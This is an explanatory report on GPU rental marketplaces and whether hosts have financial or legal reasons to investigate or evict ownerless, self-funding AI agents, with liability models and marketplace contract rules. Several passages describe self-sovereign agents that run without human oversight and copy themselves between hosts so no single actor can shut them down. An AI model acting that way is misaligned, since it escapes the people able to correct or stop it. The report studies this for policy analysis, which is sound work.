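# Do paid GPU hosts have any incentive to investigate or evict a profitable tenant?

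## The host, the tenant and the decision

A GPU marketplace lets people who own graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI software) rent them to strangers by the hour. The marketplace lists the machines, matches owners with renters and handles payment. The owner is the host, and the renter is the tenant. Two well-known marketplaces are Akash, which settles payments on a blockchain, and Vast.ai, which keeps its accounts in dollars but also accepts cryptocurrency.

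A tenant can be a person, a company or a program that holds its own cryptocurrency wallet. Such a program may sometimes keep earning money and paying rent after the person who launched it has died or lost interest, with nobody left in charge of it. The host earns the same from that tenant as from any other, which raises the question of whether the host has any reason to find out or do anything about it.

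### How a lease works

In the process described in Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the tenant first writes a specification of the software to run, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price, and locks up a deposit of at least about 5 ACT. ACT is a compute credit pegged to the dollar, which tenants get by destroying some of Akash's own token, AKT, or by paying with a card. Hosts then have about five minutes to bid.

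No human on the host's side has to read the tenant's request. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes an automatic bidding process in which the host's software checks whether the machine can meet the request and offers a price. The host also puts down a deposit for each bid and gets it back when the bid closes, according to Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*. The tenant creates the lease by accepting a bid, and only then sends the host a manifest, the detailed list of programs to run. The programs usually start within a minute.

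The host receives payment from the tenant's deposit with every new block on the chain, about every six seconds. A bid of 0.01 ACT per block comes to 6 ACT, or roughly $6, an hour. The lease ends when the tenant closes it, the deposit runs out, or the host closes it, which the guide marks as "rare".

On Vast.ai, the host first posts an offer with a price and an end date. Once a tenant accepts it, the host cannot raise the price or shorten the term. Tenants buy credit in advance, by card or in cryptocurrency, and Vast.ai charges them by the second, according to the *Billing* section of its documentation. When the credit reaches zero, the system stops the tenant's machines. If the tenant has no card on file, it also deletes their data, after a short grace period for accounts with a spending history.

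Akash's mechanics may change because its token holders voted in autumn 2026 to move from their own blockchain to Solana, a larger one (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). The move will take 24 months, according to Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026).

### Who the hosts are and what they earn

Akash Network describes its hosts as individuals or organisations with spare capacity, from data centres to personal servers. In February 2026 it extended that range to smaller hosts with a programme for people with one good computer at home, which it announced in *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*. Former cryptocurrency miners are also likely recruits, since Ethereum's switch away from mining in September 2022 left many owners of graphics cards looking for another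 use for them. A funding proposal to Akash Network credits incentive programmes with bringing in more than 1,100 high-end GPUs, so some of the larger hosts came for a subsidy as well as for rent.

Hosts on Vast.ai set their own prices. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, recorded their asking prices on 31 May 2026. The last column below multiplies the median by 720 hours to give a month's rent, before electricity and fees, for a card that is never idle.

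| GPU | Lowest price per hour | Median price per hour | Full month at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 | $0.34 | $245 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.40 | $0.94 | $677 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $864 |
| A100 SXM | $0.67 | $1.14 | $821 |
| H100 SXM | $1.47 | $4.18 | $3,010 |

These are asking prices, and tenants take the cheap offers first. Basu's RTX 3090 rentals for one experiment cost between $0.17 and $0.28 an hour, well under the median, so hosts probably earn less than the last column shows. For comparison, conventional clouds charged between $2.99 and $6.16 an hour for an H100 in July 2026, according to Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026).

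Occupancy matters as much as price, because it determines how soon a host can replace a tenant. It can also change within weeks. In May 2026, after someone released software for mining a new cryptocurrency called Pearl, occupancy of the cheaper GPUs on Vast.ai (about 2,000 machines) rose from roughly 57% to 94%, and their prices rose 38% in two weeks.

Akash had far more unused GPU capacity. It reported average GPU utilisation of 60% for 2025, which it called industry-leading. The research firm Messari put utilisation at about 34% in the first quarter of 2026, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an independent analysis of the token, includes a June 2026 snapshot in which 119 of 249 GPUs were in use. The three sources may not measure utilisation in the same way, but both 2026 figures imply that more than half the GPUs were earning nothing.

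Akash hosts earned little on average in that first quarter. Messari counted an average of 58 active hosts and 583 active leases, with $253,250 in lease revenue for the quarter, according to TokenPost, a cryptocurrency news site. That is about $1,450 a month per host and $145 a month per lease. Tenants also opened 43,540 new leases in those three months, so the average lease must have lasted little more than a day. A tenant that stays for months and never misses a payment is therefore an unusually good customer.

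### The agent with no owner

The most careful definition of such a tenant comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts without needing a human to take part. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
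- Resource autonomy: it gets, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going with no fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

The money has to add up. Over some period, such as a week, expected revenue must at least match operating cost:

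$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

Here R is revenue, M is the cost of running the AI model, T is the cost of outside tools, S is the cost of rented servers and storage, F is transaction fees, and W is the money wasted on failed attempts. The host's rent is one of these costs, and for an agent that runs its own model on a rented GPU it is probably most of the total. At the May median price, an RTX 4090 rents for $158 a week. Qu and colleagues cite one report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would have covered the card's rent and left around $40 for everything else.

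This definition only partly overlaps with that of an ownerless agent, which pays its own way while no person or firm is currently in charge of it. A self-sovereign agent can still have someone behind it. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, the developer shares the agent's wallet and can withdraw the funds it runs on. An agent can also lose its owner long before it is able to copy itself anywhere. An ownerless tenant needs only the first two properties, and Qu and colleagues place such agents at the second of four levels of independence. An agent at that level funds itself but still depends on one host, so closing its lease stops it however much money it holds. Agents at the higher levels can move between hosts, which makes any single eviction less effective.

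An agent can end up without an owner even if nobody planned it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, lists three ways this can happen: the owner dies, loses the cryptographic keys, or belonged to an online collective that has dissolved. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change, and a dead owner's wallet keeps making payments just as it would if the owner were asleep.

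In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agents and little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They relied mainly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*.

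The index contains 240 projects with a combined value of $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If an agent took on such projects at random and clients paid only for work of professional quality, it would earn roughly $15 per attempt at the old success rate and $97 at the new one. These estimates are generous, since they assume that clients would hire the agent and that it does as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Still, $97 can pay for a good deal of computing, which $15 often cannot.

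Developers control access to all three of those models, so an agent that uses them buys answers over the internet. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, points out that such an agent can run from an ordinary laptop. An agent running its own model needs much more powerful hardware. The agents that now earn the most therefore have the least need to rent a GPU. An agent that does need one must use a model whose weights it can copy, and will probably earn less.

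Qu and colleagues also complained that no benchmark compared an agent's revenue with its costs. Researchers have begun to fill that gap. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes work on whether trading agents still make money once they are charged for their own inference. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) checks agents' purchases against payments settled on a blockchain, but it tests whether agents spend a client's money well. The evidence on whether an agent can pay its own rent month after month still comes mostly from individual cases, a few of which are on record.

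### Looking and evicting

A host with such a tenant must make two separate decisions, whether to investigate and whether to evict. Investigating means making any effort to learn who the tenant is or what its programs do. Evicting means ending the lease against the tenant's wish. A host can investigate and then keep the tenant, or evict with hardly any investigation.

Investigating or evicting a tenant is mechanically simple on Akash. Akash Network's *Lease Management* shows that a host can list the manifests on its machines and print any of them with a single command. The printout includes the programs, their settings and the tenant's blockchain address, but not the tenant's name. The host can also monitor GPU usage. Basu found that Pearl mining used 95–100% of a card's computing power but under 30% of its memory bandwidth, a pattern quite unlike that of a language model answering questions.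 A host could therefore tell a miner from an AI service without reading any files.

Neither method shows whether anyone is still in charge of a tenant's work, because that isn't stored on the machine. An ownerless agent running a language model would have much the same manifest and load as a small company running the same model. The host would have to ask, and Vast.ai gives hosts no established way to message a tenant. Investigation may get harder still, because Akash Network spent part of 2026 building support for confidential computing, which shields a tenant's work from the owner of the hardware.

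Evicting a tenant takes one more command. The host closes its bid, which stops both the tenant's programs and the rent. The command accepts one of four reason codes: instability, planned decommissioning, a tenant that never sent its manifest, and "unspecified". None covers abuse or doubts about who the tenant is. A host that evicted an ownerless agent would presumably choose "unspecified", so even a complete on-chain record of closures couldn't show how often hosts act on suspicion.

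Some hosts want to get rid of certain tenants. An Akash Network operations guide includes a script that closes any lease running a program on the host's unwanted list. The script can act only after a lease exists, because the host doesn't know before then what the tenant will run. A host using it evicts tenants automatically, without investigating them individually. Vast.ai is stricter with hosts, who commit to serving each tenant until the agreed end date and face penalties for stopping early.

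### Why the orderly tenant is the hard case

GPU hosts, like other landlords, usually investigate a tenant because something has gone wrong. A tenant that pays, stays within its resource limits and draws no complaints gives them none of the usual reasons to look into it.

A tenant can't fall far behind on payment, because both marketplaces take the money in advance and cut the tenant off when it runs out. Heavy use isn't a warning sign either, because the tenant has rented a fixed share of a machine and may use all of it, and Vast.ai tells hosts to expect GPUs to run near their limit. The remaining trigger is a complaint from outside, such as a report that the machine is sending spam, but an agent that sells honest work to willing customers gives nobody reason to complain. If the host looks anyway, it will most likely find a manifest like hundreds of others.

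No published study has tested what hosts do with a tenant like this. *Signals in the Noise* comes closest, but it concerns how outside observers might spot such agents.

Four factors affect the host's choice. The host has a financial reason to leave the tenant alone, since an empty machine earns nothing. The law can make a host responsible for what a tenant does, in many cases only once the host knows about it. Depending on its rules, the marketplace may reward a host for screening tenants or charge it for ending leases early. A host may also give up the rent for moral reasons, because it does not want to keep running an AI system that nobody controls.

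## Economic theory: when looking and evicting pay

Suppose a host cares only about money. Investigating a tenant (looking, for short) takes time, and evicting one loses rent. Either step makes sense only if the tenant might otherwise cost the host more, for instance through a lawsuit. The host's choice then depends on four quantities:

- D is the cost of evicting: the vacancy cost plus any penalty for ending the lease early.
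- p is the chance that the tenant is harmful.
- H is the loss a host should expect from keeping a harmful tenant. It combines the size of a likely judgment with the chance that somebody traces the harm to the host and wins.
- c is the cost of looking, which is mostly the host's time.

Assume for now that a look always reveals whether the tenant is harmful.

### The two liability rules

Under strict liability the host pays for the harm whether or not it knew. A host that doesn't look can keep the tenant and expect to lose pH, or evict it blind and lose D, so its loss is the smaller of the two. A host that looks pays c, and loses more only if the tenant proves harmful. It then evicts or keeps the tenant, whichever is cheaper. Looking pays when

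$$c < \min(pH, D) - p\,\min(D, H)$$

The right-hand side is the value of investigating. If H is no bigger than D, that value is zero, because the host would keep even a tenant it knew to be harmful. If H is bigger than D but pH is smaller than D, investigating is worth p(H − D), which is what the host saves by removing the occasional harmful tenant. If pH is bigger than D, the host would otherwise evict without investigating, so investigating is worth (1 − p)D because the host usually finds that the tenant is harmless and keeps it.

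Knowledge-based liability changes the sum completely. A host that doesn't look loses nothing. A host that looks loses

$$c + p\,\min(D, H)$$

This is never less than zero, so the host never looks, even if looking is free. Looking can only force it to choose between giving up the rent and accepting the liability. If the host learns of the harm another way, such as from an abuse report, it will evict the tenant provided that D is smaller than H. Knowledge-based liability therefore encourages hosts to evict tenants they know are harmful, but also to avoid learning which tenants are harmful.

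### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and ignore the cost of power. A host rents four GPUs to one tenant at $2 an hour each, which brings in $192 a day. If the host evicts the tenant and needs five days to find another, it loses $960 in rent. Suppose that one tenant in 200 is harmful (p = 0.5%) and that keeping a harmful one costs the host $100,000 on average, for example through a 10% chance of a $1 million judgment.

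Under strict liability, a host that doesn't look expects to lose $500 per tenant. It keeps them all, because evicting a tenant would lose it $960. A host that looks evicts one tenant in 200, at an average cost of $4.80 per tenant. Looking is therefore worth up to about $495 per tenant, enough to pay for several hours of a technician's time. Under knowledge-based liability, looking costs the host $4.80 plus c per tenant and gains it nothing.

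The example's rent of $2 an hour is somewhat low for a good GPU. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put mid-October rents for an H100 at $2.74 in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. At $2.74, D rises to $1,315, but the value of a look under strict liability falls by less than $2. The result depends far more on p and H, whose values the example assumes.

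Learning only that nobody is in charge of a tenant doesn't give the host a financial reason to evict it, because an ownerless agent isn't necessarily harmful. Eviction pays only if the chance that such an agent will do harm, multiplied by H, exceeds D. In the example, that chance must be above 0.96%. A host that thinks ownerless agents are as likely to do harm as other tenants (0.5%) would keep the agent under either rule.

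A profit-minded host also has less reason to investigate a tenant the longer that tenant goes without a complaint. Suppose a harmful tenant has an even chance of drawing a complaint in any given month. After six months without one, the chance that a tenant is harmful drops from 0.5% to under 0.008%, and the value of investigating under strict liability drops from $495 to about $8. This reasoning is weaker for an agent than for a person, since an agent can change its model or tools overnight.

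### Vacancy cost in a glut and in a shortage

Five empty days is a guess, but occupancy figures give some idea of how the gap between tenants varies. If a machine spends a share u of its time rented and the average lease lasts L days, the average gap is

$$E = L\,\frac{1-u}{u}$$

Vast.ai's cheaper GPUs were 57% occupied before the Pearl mining rush. At that occupancy, a five-day gap between tenants implies leases of about 6.6 days. Occupancy reached 94% during the rush, which would shrink the gap to about ten hours if leases stayed the same length. D in the example would then fall from $960 to $112, even with the 38% rise in rents.

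Evicting an orderly tenant may cost the host more than the rent lost in one gap between tenants, though. Suppose the tenant would have stayed another 90 days and paid $17,280. At 57% occupancy, its replacements would pay only 57% of that, so evicting it would cost the host $7,430. The table compares the three cases, all with p at 0.5% and H at $100,000.

| Situation | D | Value of a look, strict liability | Loss from a look (besides c), knowledge-based liability | Risk of harm above which eviction pays |
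|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day gap | $960 | $495 | $4.80 | 0.96% |
| Shortage, ten-hour gap | $112 | $111 | $0.56 | 0.11% |
| Tenant would have stayed 90 days, 57% occupancy | $7,430 | $463 | $37 | 7.4% |

The $111 value of a look in a shortage assumes that the host would otherwise evict without looking, because D is less than the $500 it expects to lose on an unexamined tenant. The look then only saves the host from an unnecessary eviction. But the next tenant is also a stranger, so evicting without looking helps only if the current tenant is riskier than the likely replacement. For a tenant of average risk, a look in a shortage is worth p(H − D), or about $499.

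A shortage thus makes eviction cheap but gives a host under knowledge-based liability no reason to investigate. It does lower the risk at which acting on an existing suspicion is worthwhile, from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900.

Rising rents also give hosts a reason to evict that is unrelated to harm. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius was raising hourly rates on four Nvidia GPU models by 17% to 21% from 1 October. A host can gain by replacing a tenant who has locked in the old price. After the 38% rise in May, the example's host would lose $81 during the ten-hour gap and then earn $73 a day more. The host would recover the loss in little more than a day, unless the marketplace charged a penalty for eviction.

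Higher rents can remove an agent without any decision by the host. A 38% increase raises the weekly rent of an RTX 4090 from $158 to $218, more than the roughly $200 the blogging agent earned in a week.

### Making the host responsible

If hosts have no incentive to investigate tenants, the law could try to create one. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the classic account of when it should. Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. An accountant who refuses to sign off on false accounts is a gatekeeper, and so is a host that ends a wrongdoer's lease.

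Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct. Gatekeepers must have too little private incentive to stop it. They must be able to stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere. The law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

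Harmful ownerless agents easily meet the condition about penalties, since there is nobody to fine or imprison. The sums above suggest that hosts also lack private incentives. Hosts can reliably stop an agent only if it can't move to another machine. Detection is the hardest condition to meet, because a tenant's manifest doesn't show whether anyone is in charge.

Huang's University of Chicago dissertation chapter, *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers*, summarises the condition about incentives as a requirement that gatekeepers already have some reason to keep watch. The wording Zittrain quotes instead refers to missing or inadequate incentives. GPU hosts would be poor candidates for liability on Huang's reading, but on Zittrain's their indifference is part of the case for it.

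Kraakman also distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse to deal with bad parties, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to influence them. A GPU host could usually act as a bouncer but rarely as a chaperone, because it doesn't know its tenants. Even acting as a bouncer is awkward on Akash, because a host can't inspect a tenant's work before accepting the tenant and so has to bear the cost of evicting them later.

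Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, applied similar reasoning to viruses and other malicious code. They argue that the law needn't make one party answer for another's wrongs if the wrongdoers are easy to find, can pay for the damage, and can easily settle by contract who bears the risk. An employer and a solvent delivery driver, for example, can agree on who pays for accidents. An ownerless agent meets these conditions even less well than a hacker does, because there may be nobody to find and a victim could collect at most what is in the agent's wallet.

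Where the test fails, Lichtman and Posner consider two factors. One is control, meaning whether the intermediary can detect or prevent the harm. They thought internet providers could, by comparing a customer's traffic with its usual pattern and phoning the customer about anything unusual. This method is much less useful against a tenant whose pattern never changes.

Liability also affects the level of activity. An intermediary that can't detect anything will still raise its prices if it must pay for the damage, and the risky business will shrink. Lichtman and Posner doubted that this alone could justify liability for internet providers, because new customers also bring benefits to others that the provider doesn't capture. The argument is somewhat stronger for hosts, since a small price rise would drive out an agent near break-even. But it would also drive out poor students and struggling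 start-ups.

They also warned against letting a party escape liability by arranging not to know, which they called letting it "stick its head in the sand". Confidential computing would let a host say truthfully that it cannot see what its tenants run. It has good uses, such as protecting medical data from the owner of the machine, but a host whose liability depends on what it knows would also want it to avoid liability.

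*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) sets a stricter standard. It argues that gatekeeper liability must deter wrongdoing at lower cost than holding the wrongdoers themselves liable, and that the conditions for this are hard to establish. This is a serious objection in corporate fraud, where there are managers and companies to sue. It is weaker when the wrongdoer is an ownerless agent, although the person who launched the agent may still be worth pursuing.

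### Hua and Spier's model

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, turned these arguments into a formal model. A platform deals with business customers, some harmful and the rest safe. Each customer knows which kind it is, but the platform doesn't. Harmful customers gain more from each deal and hurt outsiders more often, and their deals do more damage than they are worth. The platform charges everyone the same fee f and chooses e, the chance of catching and blocking each harmful customer. Its profit is

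$$\Pi(e) = (1-e)\lambda(f - \theta_b w) + (1-\lambda)(f - \theta_g w) - k(e)$$

Here λ is the share of harmful customers, θ<sub>b</sub> and θ<sub>g</sub> are the chances that a deal with a harmful or a safe customer, respectively, causes harm, w is the damages the platform pays per incident, and k(e) is the cost of checking.

The platform gains from blocking a harmful customer only if the fee is smaller than the damages it expects to pay (f < θ<sub>b</sub>w). This is the same comparison as D against H for a host. Hua and Spier prove in their first proposition that if w is zero and the customers can't pay much themselves, the platform takes the harmful customers' money and does no checking.

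An example with invented numbers shows how much liability it takes to change that. Suppose a safe customer gains $40 from a deal and a harmful one gains $60. Harm occurs in 1% of deals with safe customers and 10% of deals with harmful ones, and each incident costs $1,000. Customers cannot pay damages. The platform then charges $40, the most a safe customer will pay, and starts checking customers only once its own liability exceeds $400 per incident.

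The best level of liability for society in this example is $800. When customers can pay nothing, Hua and Spier's result simplifies to

$$w^* = d - \frac{\alpha_b - \alpha_g}{\theta_b}$$

where d is the harm and α<sub>b</sub> − α<sub>g</sub> is the extra gain that harmful customers make. The answer is below the full $1,000 because the platform ignores what blocked customers lose. If it had to pay for everything, it would spend too much on checking.

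The platform in this model could stand for a host or the marketplace. Either way, the model fits an ownerless agent fairly well, since the agent can't pay damages and its victims are mostly outsiders who never agreed to deal with it. Hua and Spier find less need for liability when the victims are buyers who know the risks, because a platform that lets in bad sellers then loses buyers. That pressure doesn't protect strangers who receive an agent's spam.

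Hua and Spier assume that harmful customers gain the most from the platform, an assumption that fits GPU rental badly. Under it, the platform can't drive them out with a higher fee without also losing safe customers, unless victims can collect a good deal from the harmful customers themselves. But an agent living from week to week on small jobs may gain the least, in which case a higher price would remove it before the host had to check anything.

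Marketplaces also have weak incentives to police sellers. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that gives buyers signals about which sellers are good. When accurate signals cost nothing, the platform does best by always recognising good sellers, but it may also give some bad sellers a good signal because their sales bring in revenue. Up to a certain error rate, these false signals don't affect its profit. In *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and Van Loo argue that courts and legislators have overlooked such incentives, and that automated monitoring is now cheap enough to undermine the economic case for broad immunity.

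### Why strict liability may not make hosts look

The example, in which strict liability looks like a simple solution, assumes that an investigation always finds the truth and leaves no records. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) reports a problem that Arlen identified in 1994. A firm that monitors for misconduct prevents some of it, but its records make it easier to prove the misconduct it failed to prevent. If the second effect is large enough, the firm may not monitor at all, even under strict liability.

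In the worked example, suppose a look catches only 30% of harmful tenants. If looking doesn't change the 10% chance that a court holds the host responsible for the ones it misses, the look is worth about $149. If the host's logs raise that chance to 20%, looking leaves the host about $201 worse off, before counting c. Looking stops paying once the logs raise the chance above roughly 14%.

A negligence rule, under which a host pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, avoids this. The same poor check would be worth about $499 to the host, since it excuses the host from paying for the harmful tenants the check misses. But the host is then tempted to carry out the cheapest check that will satisfy a court. Kraakman adds that negligence doesn't make firms bear the full cost of their business and does little to encourage precautions other than monitoring. He also describes mixed rules, such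 as strict liability with a legal privilege that keeps a firm's own audits out of court.

In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier (2023) compare strict liability with negligence for platforms that earn money from both consumers and advertisers, and find that either rule can motivate socially efficient behaviour. GPU hosts differ from these platforms in that a host's logs may be the only evidence of what an ownerless tenant did, which favours negligence.

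Hosts might also pass the cost of expected losses on to tenants instead of investigating them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms and charges per token (a chunk of text). In its analysis, making the supplier liable for accidents raises the supplier's fees but leaves every firm's safety investment and profit unchanged. In the worked example, a host could cover the $500 it expects to lose by adding 8.7% to the rent on a 30-day lease. But a rival that could investigate reliably for $50 would need to add only about 1%, so it could undercut the host. Passing on the cost works best when investigating is unreliable or expensive, as it probably is for ownerless agents.

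### The risk of removing too many

The usual objection to making intermediaries liable is that they will throw out innocent customers. Lichtman and Posner quote the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who argues that a provider gains little from any one risky subscriber and so will purge them all. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) argued that providers don't capture the full value of the conduct they police. An ownerless agent that translates documents well may be worth far more to its clients than the rent it pays, but a host deciding whether to evict it considers only the rent.

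Lichtman and Posner accept that there is a problem but think it is an ordinary one. They point out that restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, yet nobody concludes that restaurants should be exempt from the health code. They would subsidise the marginal customer instead of weakening the liability. A subsidy makes sense for households that might otherwise go offline, but a government seems very unlikely to subsidise GPU rentals for programs that nobody owns.

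Katyal is right when a tenant's risk exceeds D/H and the next tenant is likely to be safer, because evicting without investigating then becomes attractive to the host. During a shortage, D/H is about one in 900, so hosts under strict liability would have reason to evict anyone who looked slightly unusual. With half the machines empty, as on Akash in 2026, the same hosts would tolerate much more risk.

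Mistaken suspicions make looking less worthwhile. Suppose a look catches 10% of harmful tenants and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In the worked example, the look is then worth less than $2 to the host, and about 99 of every 100 evicted tenants would be harmless. Hua and Spier find that such errors weaken a platform's incentive to check, since it loses the fees of safe customers. They conclude that liability should then be at least as high as it would be without the errors. That follows from their assumption that the harm outweighs the harmful customer's gain, which is doubtful for ownerless agents as a group.

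Huang adds that strict hosts can push bad tenants onto lenient ones. Each host then has a reason to be slightly stricter than the others, and they all end up checking too much. He gives the example of banks that left Caribbean countries rather than risk penalties for money laundering, so customers there lost access to banking. Hosts on an anonymous marketplace are less likely to behave this way, since tenants can't easily tell which hosts check.

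### Hosts as they actually are

Few hosts care only about money, and conscience can change the calculation in two opposite ways. Some hosts want to prevent harm even if they would never hear of it. For them, the amount they would give up to prevent it works like H under strict liability. In the example, such a host would spend $10 on a look only if it valued preventing one harmful tenancy at more than $2,960. Most of that figure comes from having to look at 200 tenants to find a harmful one. In a shortage, the figure is still about $2,110.

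Other people mainly want to avoid knowingly doing wrong. They feel guilty only once they know, so guilt, like knowledge-based liability, gives them another reason not to look. Experiments are needed to tell which sort of host is more common, and a later section discusses that question.

Repeated dealing could weaken or strengthen a host's incentive to investigate and evict. A host that often evicts tenants on suspicion may get a bad reputation and lose good tenants, which adds to D. But Kraakman's 1998 survey mentions reputation as a way to make a threat to monitor believable. A host known for checking could deter harmful tenants without checking very often. This works only if tenants know the host's record, and few will bother to find out on a marketplace where software picks the cheapest suitable machine.

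The model's most damaging weakness is its assumption that hosts can pay a judgment. H was a 10% chance of a $1 million judgment, which someone renting out a home computer probably couldn't pay. If a court could collect only $5,000 from the host, H falls to $500. That is less than the $960 cost of evicting, so the host would do better to keep a tenant it *knew* to be harmful. At a 10% chance of losing in court, eviction pays only if a court could collect at least $9,600 from the host. Even a host with more than that could put its machines in a company with few assets, like the taxi firms Lichtman and Posner describe that make each cab a separate corporation.

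Lichtman and Posner assume that the intermediary can pay damages, though they admit this may not hold for catastrophic harm. Hua and Spier's assumptions likewise guarantee that the platform never makes a loss. Assuming the ability to pay is reasonable for a large data centre, but for a home host the assumption fails at quite ordinary sums. The argument for moving liability from the agent to the host then also supports moving it from the host to the marketplace.

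## What marketplace contracts and network rules reward

In the worked example, evicting a tenant cost the host $960, all of it in lost rent. A marketplace can raise that cost by fining hosts who cut a tenant off or by ranking them lower in its listings. It can also make investigating harder by forbidding hosts to look at what their tenants run. GPU marketplaces use both kinds of rules to some extent, mostly to reassure tenants that a stranger's machine will stay available until their job finishes.

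### Ending a lease early

Vast.ai gives hosts very little freedom to end rentals early. A host who withdraws a machine from the listings must still keep it running until the last rental already agreed ends. The rules are undated.

But the host chooses the end date, so it can remove a tenant by waiting for the rental to end and declining to extend it. A host that lists a machine for a week at a time can drop any tenant within a week and lose only the rent from the empty days. But Vast.ai extends rentals for a whole machine at once, so a host with four tenants on one machine can't keep three and drop the fourth. A host that uses discounts to attract long rentals gives up most of this flexibility.

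The marketplace TensorDock pays its hosts in ordinary money. Under its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024), a host with documented evidence of illegal activity by a customer may ask to end its contract. TensorDock then pays for use only up to the date of the notice, and gets 14 days of free access to everything the host provided so that it can move customers' data elsewhere. A host can also leave, or withdraw a server, without giving a reason, but it must give a month's written notice if customers are using its machines. Nothing in the agreement stops the rent during that month.

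In the worked example, 14 free days at $192 a day cost the host $2,688 and raise D, the cost of evicting, to $3,648. With a month's notice, D stays at $960 and the host collects another $5,760 while it waits. A host that discovers a crime therefore loses $2,688 by reporting it instead of quietly giving notice. The free days give innocent customers time to move, but the host that found the crime pays for them. The clause also covers all the host's machines, so a host with ten such machines, all rented, would give up $26,880.

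TensorDock's agreement, last updated on 26 March 2024, is probably still in force, but it may bind fewer hosts than it used to. The cloud company Voltage Park (2025) announced on 26 March 2025 that it had bought TensorDock. The agreement was still on TensorDock's website that September, and the site's legal pages were still up in March 2026. According to *TensorDock Alternatives for Reliable GPUs (July 2026)* (2026), published by the competitor Thunder Compute, TensorDock's own monitor recorded about 6% availability in October 2025 and none in November, with a partial recovery since. In August 2026, a comparison by another competitor, the cloud company Runpod, still listed TensorDock as a marketplace of independent hosts.

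Akash lets a host close its bid at any time, which ends the lease at once and without a fine. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, also known as AEP-82 (Akash Enhancement Proposal 82), added an optional notice period on 11 June 2026. It works as follows:

1. A tenant may ask for a minimum notice period when it requests bids. Hosts that offer no notice period, or a shorter one, can't bid. A host may also offer one to a tenant that hasn't asked.
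2. The blockchain records the agreed period with the lease. It must be between one hour and 30 days, although token holders can change these limits.
3. A host that wants the tenant out sends a message that gives a reason and starts the clock.
4. Until the deadline, the blockchain rejects any attempt by the host to close the lease. The tenant keeps paying full rent and can leave whenever it likes.
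5. After the deadline, either side can close the lease.

The proposal gives three reasons why a host might need to close a lease: maintenance, retiring old equipment and moving resources between tenants. It makes no exception for crime or abuse, so a host that agreed to 30 days and then finds a tenant sending out malware can't close the lease sooner.

Akash Network's *Reclamation*, a guide for hosts, says that hosts offer a notice period only if they switch it on. It warns that the period is a commitment and applies to every bid the host makes. As of November 2026, Akash's standard command-line tool had no command for starting the notice period. A host that had switched the option on and relied on that tool couldn't evict anyone and had to wait for the tenant to leave or run out of money.

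A host can get around all of this by deleting the tenant's programs and leaving the lease open, because the programs run on its own hardware and the blockchain controls only the lease and the payments. An ordinary tenant would notice and close the lease, but an ownerless agent that existed only on that machine couldn't, so the host would presumably go on collecting rent until the deposit ran out. This would cheat the tenant, but AEP-82 sets no penalty for it. For a dishonest host, secretly switching off an ownerless agent would pay better than keeping or evicting it.

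### Fines, scores and slashing

TensorDock guarantees its customers a level of service and charges hosts who fall short of it. If a server disconnects for between two minutes and an hour through the host's fault, the host pays five hours of that server's earnings. For a longer outage, the host pays five times the server's hourly earnings for every hour of the outage. If the host's hardware also loses the customer's data, TensorDock can charge up to the server's earnings for the previous month.

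The machine in the worked example earns $8 an hour, so a day's outage would cost the host $960 in fines, and data loss would cost up to $5,760. TensorDock gives the outage fines to the affected customer, even if the host caused the outage by cutting off a criminal tenant.

TensorDock makes one exception that favours vigilant hosts, which is that it doesn't count a disconnection as downtime if the host's security policies caused it by identifying malicious traffic. A host can therefore use a filter to cut off tenants who attack other computers without being penalised. A tenant whose traffic isn't malicious wouldn't trigger such a filter, and the exception doesn't cover a host that disconnects a tenant because of who or what it is.

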